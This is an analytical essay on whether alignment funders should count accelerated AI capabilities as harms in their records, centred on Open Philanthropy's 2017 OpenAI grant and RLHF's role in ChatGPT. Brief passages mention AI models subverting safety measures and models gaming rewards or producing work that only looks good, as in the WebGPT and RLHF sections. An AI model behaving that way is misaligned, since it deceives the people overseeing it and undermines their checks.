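# Counting accelerated AI capabilities against the record of alignment funders

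## What a funder's record is and why harms might belong in it

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophic behaviour. AI companies do much of it, and a small group of philanthropic funders pays for a large share of the rest. These funders ask donors to trust their judgement partly because of what their earlier funding achieved. A funding record is an account of what a funder's past grants and investments brought about. Donors and critics use it to judge the funder's skill and guide later funding.

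Some of the people and organisations these funders supported also made AI more capable, or made it capable sooner. In this field, "capabilities" means what an AI system can do, whether or not it does it safely. A "speed-up" is how much earlier powerful AI arrives because of an action, which may be days, weeks or years. If speed-ups do harm, a grant that helped cause one may deserve negative credit, which is an entry in the record for the harm, subtracted from the grant's benefits. Funders rarely publish such entries, and people in the field disagree about whether they should.

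### Who pays for alignment research

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, and expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026.

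Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of that to AI. The fund's main 2026 round came to $63.13 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller but reached people the others missed. It began in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes giving money where it does the most good. Its grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000, and many went to individuals. It gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and closed in August 2026. A new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

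Public bodies play a smaller part. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on AI interpretability and control.

Funders' records overlap because funders often pay for the same work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of one research group. If each of these three funders includes all of the group's achievements in its record, the achievements are counted three times, and any harms would be too.

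### How funders judge grants

A malaria charity can check whether fewer people in a district fell ill, but funders of alignment research have no such measure because the catastrophe they hope to prevent has not happened and may never happen. *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page on the new Transformative AI Fund by the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, concedes that impact in this area is hard to measure. Funders therefore rely heavily on the judgement of their staff and advisers, and on proxies such as citations, adoption of a method, or the jobs trainees later take.

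Coefficient Giving finds most of its AI safety grants through its own research, without an open application. For AI governance grants, it publishes a list of considerations, including the applicant's track record and awareness of risks, but it doesn't weight them and assesses each proposal as a whole. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager led the review of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Colleagues could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average cleared a threshold, at one point 2.9. Negative scores let managers record the harm they expected before a grant was made, whereas a funding record covers what happened afterwards.

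The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses more mathematics, though the inputs are still personal estimates. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method. Twelve evaluators each drew curves estimating how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, then revised them in discussion. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software then turned the curves into grants, and Tallinn could adjust the result. A few enthusiastic evaluators can be enough to win an applicant a large recommendation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from one panel of three evaluators. A separate panel of three recommended nothing. The published table shows only $0 for that panel, so readers can't tell whether its members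 thought the grant useless, thought it harmful, or preferred other applicants.

In 2026 the fund's organisers added a step for cases of sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether an action's total effect is good or bad. According to Manifund, they invited nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed, and to give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The opinions are not binding. The disputes were not necessarily about speeding up AI, since the organisers' stated worries that year included work that would inflame public debate. Still, by adding this step, a large funder acknowledged that some grants in this field might do more harm than good.

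### The argument for counting harm

When funders describe their past work to donors, they mostly list successes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), for example, cites tests of dangerous capabilities that developers and evaluators now run before a model's release, training courses with more than 4,500 participants, and early support for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep safety measures working even when a model tries to subvert them. The UK's AI Security Institute has since taken up that line of work. The article admits to the organisation doing too little, in that it was slow to see that better AI had raised the returns to technical safety work, but it lists no grant that did damage. Because the article is an appeal to new donors, the omission is weak evidence of what the staff discuss among themselves, but it does show what kind of record the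 organisation offers in public.

Coefficient Giving claims a share of the credit for Redwood's later influence, although it did none of the research. It paid people who developed an idea while few others were working on it, and a government institute later took the idea up. The funder's claim rests on having funded the start of that chain. A similar chain could end with a company releasing a more powerful model a year early. If funding the start is enough to earn credit for Redwood, it seems to be enough to earn negative credit for the early release.

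The case for speculative grants rests on successes that nobody could have foreseen in any detail, so a funder that counts those successes has little reason to leave out a harm because it was unforeseeable too. A funder that backs long shots expects most of them to achieve nothing and a few to do enough good to make up for the rest. Because its results depend on rare large effects, its record is especially sensitive to leaving out the bad ones. Suppose that nine grants in ten appear to achieve nothing and the tenth produces 100 units of benefit, for a recorded total of 100. If one of the nine apparent failures in fact did 80 units of harm, the true total is 20.

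A better answer rests on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant, the person or the discovery. Companies have strong commercial reasons to find anything that makes their products more capable, so they would probably have found it soon anyway. They have weaker reasons to find methods whose only use is to prevent a distant catastrophe. A funder can therefore apply the same standard to benefits and harms and still find large benefits and small harms. This argument is strong, but it also reduces the credit a funder can take for safety work. Customers want AI that is reliable and that they can understand, so companies would have done some of the celebrated safety work unprompted.

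The usual proxies make the problem worse because they measure influence but not whether it helped or harmed. A method that every AI company adopts may have made models safer, more profitable, or both. Coefficient Giving presents it as a success that graduates of training programmes it supported now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who thinks those companies are moving too fast could count some of the same hires as harms.

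### Whether a speed-up is a harm

This matters only if faster AI is bad on balance. Many people in the field think it is, for two connected reasons. First, it takes time to do safety research, write laws and build institutions that can enforce them, and if powerful AI arrives a year sooner, there is a year less for all of this. Second, one speed-up can lead to another, because once a company shows that a product is possible and sells, its rivals have reason to hurry and to shorten their testing. Tallinn's funding priorities, which include speed limits on AI development and off-switches, reflect this view.

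Others disagree, including some funders of safety work. Coefficient Giving argues that progress in AI has given safety researchers useful tools, drawn more qualified people into the field and increased politicians' interest in the risks. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds research on AI safety, but Manifund describes its wider AI portfolio as aimed more at beneficial uses and accelerating capabilities. A funder with those aims might count a speed-up as a success.

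### Three routes to a speed-up

A grant made for safety can bring powerful AI forward in several ways, and they raise different problems for the record.

Capabilities spillover is a gain in capability or commercial usefulness that comes as a by-product of safety work. For example, a safety researcher's method for making models follow instructions faithfully also makes them better products. The best-known candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its outputs. Because the benefit and the harm come from the same finding, a funder often cannot fund one without the other.

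Direct capabilities work is different because its immediate aim is greater capability. People who worry about AI risk have sometimes built stronger systems, for instance because they believed that safety research needs advanced models to study, or that careful people should be at the forefront of AI development. A funder that paid for their training or early careers contributed to those systems indirectly.

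A funder can enable an AI company without contributing any technical ideas. It funds the company, its grantees go to work there, or its public support makes the company look responsible to recruits and officials. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the usual example. This kind of harm is the hardest to measure, because one has to estimate how the company would have fared with other money, other employees and a slightly different reputation.

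### Three uses of a record

People also consult funding records for different purposes, and the purpose affects how a past harm should count. Some want to praise or blame the funder, which depends on whether it acted well given what it knew. Others want to predict whether it will choose well if someone gives it more money. Others want to choose the next grant, and for that purpose only future effects matter.

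Suppose that in 2019 a fund gives two researchers $300,000 to develop a method by which a language model checks its own reasoning line by line, so that people can catch its false statements. The fund's staff estimate a 20 percent chance that safety teams will adopt the method, a benefit they value at 100 units. They also estimate a 10 percent chance that companies will use it to build stronger products sooner, a harm they set at 60 units. The expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 14 units, and they decide the grant is worth the money. Safety teams then adopt the method, and companies use it to release powerful coding systems four months earlier than they otherwise would have. The grant counts for 100 units in a record of successes alone, but only 40 in a record that also includes harm.

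The staff deserve fairly little blame. They thought about the danger, wrote down a figure and took a reasonable bet. If they had never asked whether the method might have commercial uses, the same four months would look careless. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, applies a similar standard when he praises researchers whose ambitious safety projects came to nothing, unless their efforts were "likely to be actively harmful". The word "likely" makes the standard depend on what people could have known at the time. In a reply, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised a different kind of harm. He thought that one such programme, the attempt to understand models from their internal workings, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have been doing instead. A careful record would keep this kind of loss to safety separate from the acceleration of capabilities.

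In assessing the staff's skill, their accuracy matters more than their good faith. If an event they thought 10 percent likely happens once, that proves little. But suppose they made twenty grants, estimated a 10 percent chance each time that companies would exploit the results, and companies exploited eight. If the estimates were accurate, we would expect about two. If the grants were also independent of one another, eight or more would happen only about once in 2,400 such sets of twenty. A donor should conclude that the staff underestimate spillover, even if nobody deserves blame and every grant did more good than harm.

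A funder's track record is evidence about the people who made its decisions. *Closing the LTFF*, in which the manager of the Long-Term Future Fund announced its end, says the fund's name was not passed to a new team mainly because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and their successors should build their own. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* likewise declines to apply its assessment of the old fund to the new one. By that reasoning, the old fund's mistakes do not count against the new team either. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, has promised quarterly reports on what it pays for and why. Outsiders could use these to check the reasoning behind a grant, but would need later follow-up to learn its results.

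Choosing the next grant requires a different calculation. Suppose the two researchers return in 2026 with a similar proposal. If the fund now puts the chance of spillover at 40 percent, in line with eight cases out of twenty, the expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = −4, and the fund should refuse. But the companies may since have developed comparable methods of their own, so that another one would bring their products forward by only a few days. If that cuts the possible harm from 60 units to 5, the expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 18, and the fund should make the grant. Neither calculation subtracts the four months already lost, because no decision about the new proposal can recover them.

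## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Critics who want a funder's record to include harms usually begin with a grant from March 2017. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, was then a nonprofit research laboratory little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended giving it $30 million in three annual instalments of $10 million. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

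### What Open Philanthropy expected

OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support that OpenAI could spend as it liked, together with the seat on the board. In a public account, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, fitted that description best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the association would make safety work more respectable and improve the career prospects of people who wanted to do it.

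The grant was much larger than any other that Open Philanthropy had made in this field. Its staff defended the size partly by forecasting that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. This forecast was very good, and a donor assessing the staff's skill should give them credit for it, whatever the grant achieved.

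Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. It also explained that its view of which laboratories mattered most rested largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for the grantee. The advice was right about OpenAI's importance, but relying on a grantee's employees is a poor way to find out whether a grant might do harm.

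Open Philanthropy did not list faster AI progress as a possible harm anywhere in the account. It expected continuing progress in AI to be good for society overall, with some risks from accidents and misuse, and it thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. The only danger it discussed at any length was openness. OpenAI had initially stressed that AI should be spread widely, and Open Philanthropy worried that keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be important. The staff may have considered a speed-up in private. They warned that they couldn't communicate their full thinking about the size of the grant, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, which would not have encouraged them to dwell on the harm OpenAI might do.

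Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. In the deeper review, it would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. No such review seems to have been published, and a reader who later looked for one also found no second grant to OpenAI. He took the missing renewal as a sign of disappointment. A more mundane explanation is that by the end of the three years OpenAI had a commercial arm with much richer backers and had little need of another $10 million a year.

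### An objection from April 2017

Within weeks of the announcement, the blogger Ben Hoffman raised the danger of speeding up AI capabilities. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) argued that people worried about AI had put their money into the thing most likely to make the problem worse.

Hoffman's argument depended on whether the laboratories' research was on the path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it was, OpenAI was harmful because it gave DeepMind a close competitor. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one with a close rival may skip steps, which may lead the rival to do the same. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help groups that cared less about safety. If the research was not on that path, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and recruits away from people who worked directly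 on alignment. He pointed out that the grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four AI risk organisations combined, and that it would take up a lot of Karnofsky's time.

Readers objected that this was not a race between two laboratories. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups older than OpenAI. One commenter thought that DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol did far more to start a race, because it alarmed governments and scientists in Asia. Another expected people to take safety more seriously when they heard about it from a laboratory with impressive results.

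Much of Hoffman's case is about whether OpenAI should have existed, which Open Philanthropy didn't decide. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has since come to a similar view. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he now thinks that founding it unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow down. Musk owns a competing company and had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, so he is hardly neutral. Even if he is right, the grant came more than a year after the founding. Hoffman's essay matters more than Musk's view for the question of blame, because it shows that an outsider with no special access could see the risk of a race in spring 2017.

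### How much money $30 million was

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects OpenAI's tax filings, which readers can use to compare the grant with everything else the nonprofit received and spent. The figures for cloud computing, the rented machines on which OpenAI trained its models, come from TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023). The article also reports that Open Philanthropy's money arrived in three equal payments in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

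| Year | Donations to the nonprofit | Expenses | Cloud computing | Open Philanthropy's share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.3 million | none |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.9 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $30.6 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | not reported | 30% |

The OpenAI nonprofit's expenses fell sharply in 2019 because a new for-profit company took over most of the work. The nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding to the end of 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave between a fifth and a quarter of that.

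Few donors gave OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy did. Musk long claimed to have given $100 million, but TechCrunch calculated from the filings that he probably gave no more than $57.4 million. OpenAI (2024) put the figure below $45 million. At the 2026 trial of his suit against the company, Musk told the jury that he had given $38 million (Michigan Public, 2026). If that is right, his donations were only about a quarter larger than Open Philanthropy's. Emails released in the same case revealed a donor whose support few people had known about. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* reports that Newell, the head of the games company Valve, gave $20 million.

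The grant was a substantial part of OpenAI's early budget, but much larger funding followed. In July 2019 Microsoft invested about $1 billion in the for-profit company, roughly half of it as computing credit. Open Philanthropy's last instalment was one per cent of Microsoft's investment.

### What would have happened without it

In an online discussion in March 2023, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, described what he thought would have happened without it. He posted under his own name, and TechCrunch quoted one of the comments as his. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised money from investors before 2019. He also thought the original donors might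 have given more. He was "quite skeptical" that the grant had helped accelerate AI, and even hoped that it had slowed it down.

That hope sounds odd but has some logic. A company can raise much more money than a charity, so if donations kept OpenAI going as a charity for a few extra months, they may have delayed when it could spend at a much larger scale.

Evidence from the dispute with Musk supports part of this account. OpenAI says that its leaders had concluded by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and that by the end of that year they and Musk had agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. Meeting notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out*, record that co-founder Ilya Sutskever somewhat preferred a for-profit but could be content with a nonprofit. A shortage of donations might well have persuaded people who already leaned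 towards a for-profit. Other donors also stepped in when money ran low. When Musk held back funds during the negotiations in late 2017, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Newell's $20 million came the following year.

Moskovitz's argument was weaker when he suggested that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on "up to $1B" in grants from its first backers. OpenAI had announced commitments of that size in 2015, but by the end of 2021 its donors had given about 13 per cent of that amount, and one of the named backers never gave anything.

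Moskovitz's critics argued that even if OpenAI would have survived with less money, it would have run fewer experiments or accepted worse terms from investors. One of them wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had equally good offers elsewhere. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had made a relaxed, no-pressure invitation.

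Another critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. With $103 million, roughly what OpenAI received from everybody else, the chance of at least one such result is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.99^103). With the extra $30 million, it rises to about 74 per cent (1 − 0.99^133). On these invented odds, the grant made a real difference. If OpenAI could have raised $1 billion anyway, the chance would have been almost 100 per cent without the grant, which would have added almost nothing. The argument therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money. Moskovitz, who had sat on the board of another research laboratory, Vicarious, thought the comparison was a bad one. In his experience, investors in such laboratories responded to an exciting story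 and smaller milestones, and did not wait for one great success.

OpenAI's accounts allow a rough estimate of the grant's effect in months. OpenAI finished 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million, after receiving $20 million from Open Philanthropy. Without that money or a replacement, it would have been about $18 million short, which is a little over four months of spending at its 2018 rate. Had it found half the money elsewhere, the gap would have been about two months. A shortage at the wrong moment could have caused a longer delay, for example by ending a promising experiment or driving away a key researcher. An early sale to investors could have avoided any delay, or even saved time. Any delay at OpenAI would also have held back the whole field by less, because its rivals would have carried on. The money's direct effect was probably to speed up or slow down progress by a few weeks, though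 nobody can rule out a few months.

### What the board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the partnership, so the benefits have to come mostly from Karnofsky's time on the board. ProPublica lists him as a director in each filing from 2017 to 2021, but little public evidence shows what he did there. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but admitted that it is hard to show what difference any one director made. Another participant in the same discussion remembered hearing that the seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret. This second-hand account gives outsiders little evidence.

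Some people credit the grant with OpenAI's emphasis on alignment, but Christiano and Amodei were already working there when Open Philanthropy made it, and their interest in safety was part of what attracted the funder. OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company, notes that Christiano led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, almost exactly Karnofsky's term. Karnofsky may have won Christiano and Amodei more staff or more attention from the leadership, but he can't have been the reason they were there.

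OpenAI's retreat from openness is also hard to attribute to the grant. A commenter on Hoffman's essay credited Karnofsky and other safety-minded people with it, but Open Philanthropy had noticed the change in OpenAI's public writing before it announced the grant. Anyone who assumes that investors would have replaced most of the money should also allow that OpenAI's own staff would have pushed for much of the safety work.

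### Endorsement and recruitment

Many people in the field think the money was the least important part of the grant. Having a respected funder on its board made OpenAI look like a good place to work for people worried about AI, and a number of them joined.

The boldest estimate of the grant's consequences came from someone who approved of it. In a 2023 online discussion, he called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because a fairly small sum had bought influence over a very important organisation. But he also estimated that safety-motivated people working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and he thought the speed-up from the money was tiny by comparison. He offered no calculation and acknowledged that others put the figure lower, so the range is one informed person's guess. The capability work behind the estimate was mainly the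 scaling of language models, in which OpenAI's safety-minded researchers had a large part.

He didn't attribute the whole speed-up to the grant. Most of those people would have joined OpenAI or stayed there without it, and he thought their presence had probably been good on balance, because of their safety work and the influence they gained. But even a small share of the speed-up would matter. If the grant was responsible for 5 per cent of it, the endorsement brought powerful AI forward by about nine days at the low end of his range and nearly eight weeks at the high end. At the high end, the endorsement's effect could easily outweigh the direct effect of the money. Nobody has measured the share. That would require asking early employees why they joined, and many would not know how much the grant had affected OpenAI's reputation among their friends.

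The same discussion shows how far people can differ even when they agree on the numbers. The grant's defender imagined that it had made the AI race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, and called that an "amazingly good trade", though he thought the true speed-up was much larger. His opponent's instinct was that the harm from a 0.1 per cent speed-up would outweigh the good from a 5 per cent shift towards safety, but he added that a decent counterargument could persuade him of the opposite.

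### Verdicts before and after November 2023

Karnofsky gave his own verdict on the grant in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, published on 3 January 2023, about a month after the release of ChatGPT. The key sentence is garbled in the transcript. Karnofsky appears to say that he does not consider the grant one of Open Philanthropy's better ones, "not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was neither, or the word "don't" may be a slip, in which case he was counting it among the better ones. The next sentence begins "But certainly" and turns to things that had not worked out, which fits the favourable reading slightly better. The garbled sentence is too unclear for people on either side to quote as settled.

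Karnofsky accepted that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, a downside missing from the 2017 account. He didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and guessed that any company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also insisted that the grant was a separate matter from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

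That influence faced its hardest test in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Karnofsky had already left the board, but Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was on it. The staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. The next year's tax filing no longer lists Toner or her fellow director Tasha McCauley as board members.

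Opinions of the grant changed with events. The day after Altman's dismissal, one supporter still thought the grant had been a good bet, but he worried that Altman would either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove the safety-minded directors. After Altman did return and remove them, a critic argued that nobody involved in the grant should have any part in AI safety decisions again. He thought that the profit motive would always have prevailed, that the funder should have known this, and that the board's inability to remove Altman showed how little the funder's seat on it had been worth. Other critics said that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI credibility and got almost nothing in return.

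The grant's defenders reasonably pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, people betting on the outcome thought he might well not return. If he hadn't, a board on which safety-minded people had real influence would have removed the head of the leading AI company, and many of the grant's critics would now be calling it a triumph. An outcome that depended on a few days of negotiation in 2023 is weak evidence about whether the decision was foolish in 2017. One commenter thought the real mistake came later, when safety-minded people failed to fight harder for their places on the board. If so, the fault was in how they used their influence rather than in the decision to buy it.

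Open Philanthropy can still fairly be criticised, because it could have foreseen, though not in detail, that a laboratory needing far more money than charity could supply would come to depend on whoever supplied it. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders had recognised that need in the same months in which the grant began. A board seat is valuable only if the board can enforce its decisions, and from 2019 OpenAI depended on employees and investors who stood to lose a great deal from a confrontation.

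Testimony in Musk's suit, which a jury rejected in May 2026, gives some support to the 2023 directors' distrust of Altman. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly testified that he had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board. Her testimony doesn't change how much influence the directors had.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, so one of the two advisers named in Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure now helps oversee the company. It would be a stretch to credit the grant for his appointment. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's governance, points out that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and that the deadline was about six weeks away.

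Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published an assessment of the grant since the November 2023 crisis. The fullest assessments from its side are still Moskovitz's forum comments and Karnofsky's interview, both of which predate the crisis. Both men had a personal stake in the decision.

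## Training on human feedback and the launch of ChatGPT

While Open Philanthropy was funding OpenAI, Paul Christiano and his colleagues there made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a practical way to train AI. They did this as alignment research, to train AI on goals that people can recognise but can't easily define. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, and investment in AI surged. If ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF, alignment researchers helped powerful AI arrive sooner, and that speed-up belongs in their funders' records. People who know the work well disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success and whether the gains for alignment justified the speed-up.

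### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. This works well for a video game, where the score can serve as the reward. But nobody can write a formula that measures whether a table is clean or an answer is helpful, and a program that learns from a bad formula often scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

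For a language model, the training usually runs as follows:

1. Developers give the model a request and have it write several answers.
2. People read the answers and choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

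The third step turns preferences into numbers. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another is 50 per cent when their scores are equal and about 73 per cent when the first leads by one point. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. People need to judge only a sample of answers, because the reward model can then score as many others as training requires.

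The fourth step can go wrong. The reward model only imitates human judgement, and if training pushes too hard for high scores, the language model's answers come to depend on the imitation's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point. For each answer, training tries to increase

r − β log(p_new / p_start),

where r is the answer's score, p_new is the probability that the model now writes that answer, p_start is the probability that it would have done so before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty.

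### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Academics had experimented with similar methods for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took the same basic approach as some of this earlier work but applied it to modern neural networks and much harder tasks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot moving or a program playing an Atari game, and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. Between 15 minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for the program to learn most of the tasks. With about an hour of it, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The contractors had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did.

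Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. The experiments did much to show that it was practical.

He wanted to move on to language models straight away, but a prototype he built with his colleague Alec Radford in mid-2017 didn't look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, went on to lead a larger team that got the method working. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach a model to continue a text in a positive or a physically descriptive style, and used 60,000 for summaries. The people judging the summaries liked them, but the models were copying whole sentences from the original, and the researchers suspected that the judges were relying on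 simple rules of thumb. Many alignment researchers worry that a model trained to please people may learn to produce work that only looks good, and this was a mild case of that.

OpenAI brought the method into a product with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers that people have written. They hired about 40 contractors and collected example answers to some 13,000 requests. For 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked four to nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned from these rankings, and the reinforcement learning then used 31,000 requests that needed no written or ranked answers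 in advance.

Most of the requests came from people trying out OpenAI's models, and during training the researchers put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, which suited a commercial product. The training made InstructGPT better at doing what users asked, whether or not that was safe. On tasks that required it to stick to a given text, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent of the time against 41 per cent). It produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked for toxic text.

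ChatGPT also grew out of a project called WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes the connection in *What just happened?* (2026). He recalls that John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who worked mainly on reinforcement learning, argued for seeing WebGPT as an alignment project, roughly because models would be more honest if they could look things up. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Another member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling everyone involved that the argument was obviously bad.

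As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and combined it with ideas from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT's browsing had been unreliable, but the question-and-answer format and the RLHF were already in place. Schulman, Hilton and Wu also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Alignment research therefore contributed skilled people, working software and a method to ChatGPT, and a fair account of the spillover should include all three.

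### Who paid for it

OpenAI and Google paid for most of this work. Five of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Everyone who wrote the 2019 paper worked at OpenAI, whose Alignment team ran the InstructGPT project.

Among alignment funders, the case for assigning some responsibility is strongest for Open Philanthropy, because OpenAI could spend its $30 million grant on anything. The case is weak for the first experiments, because the paper reporting them appeared only three months after the grant, and the work was probably well advanced before the money could affect it. The case is stronger for the language-model research of 2018 and 2019. Open Philanthropy supplied about a quarter of the donations to OpenAI's nonprofit from 2017 to 2019, but OpenAI relied on investors by the time of InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

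Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board does little to support the claim that Open Philanthropy was responsible for RLHF. Christiano had been writing about training on human feedback since 2015, and his manager, Dario Amodei, was keen on it too. Christiano had thought of testing the method with simulated feedback, but Amodei persuaded him to use real people from the start. Open Philanthropy's record should therefore include a modest share of RLHF's benefits and of any speed-up in AI capabilities.

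### How much RLHF added

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work that played down the commercial importance of RLHF. When critics pointed to ChatGPT, he replied that OpenAI could have trained it to imitate good dialogues, with a very similar effect. Testing this claim requires comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. A comparison with a raw language model, which has had neither kind of training, overstates the importance of RLHF.

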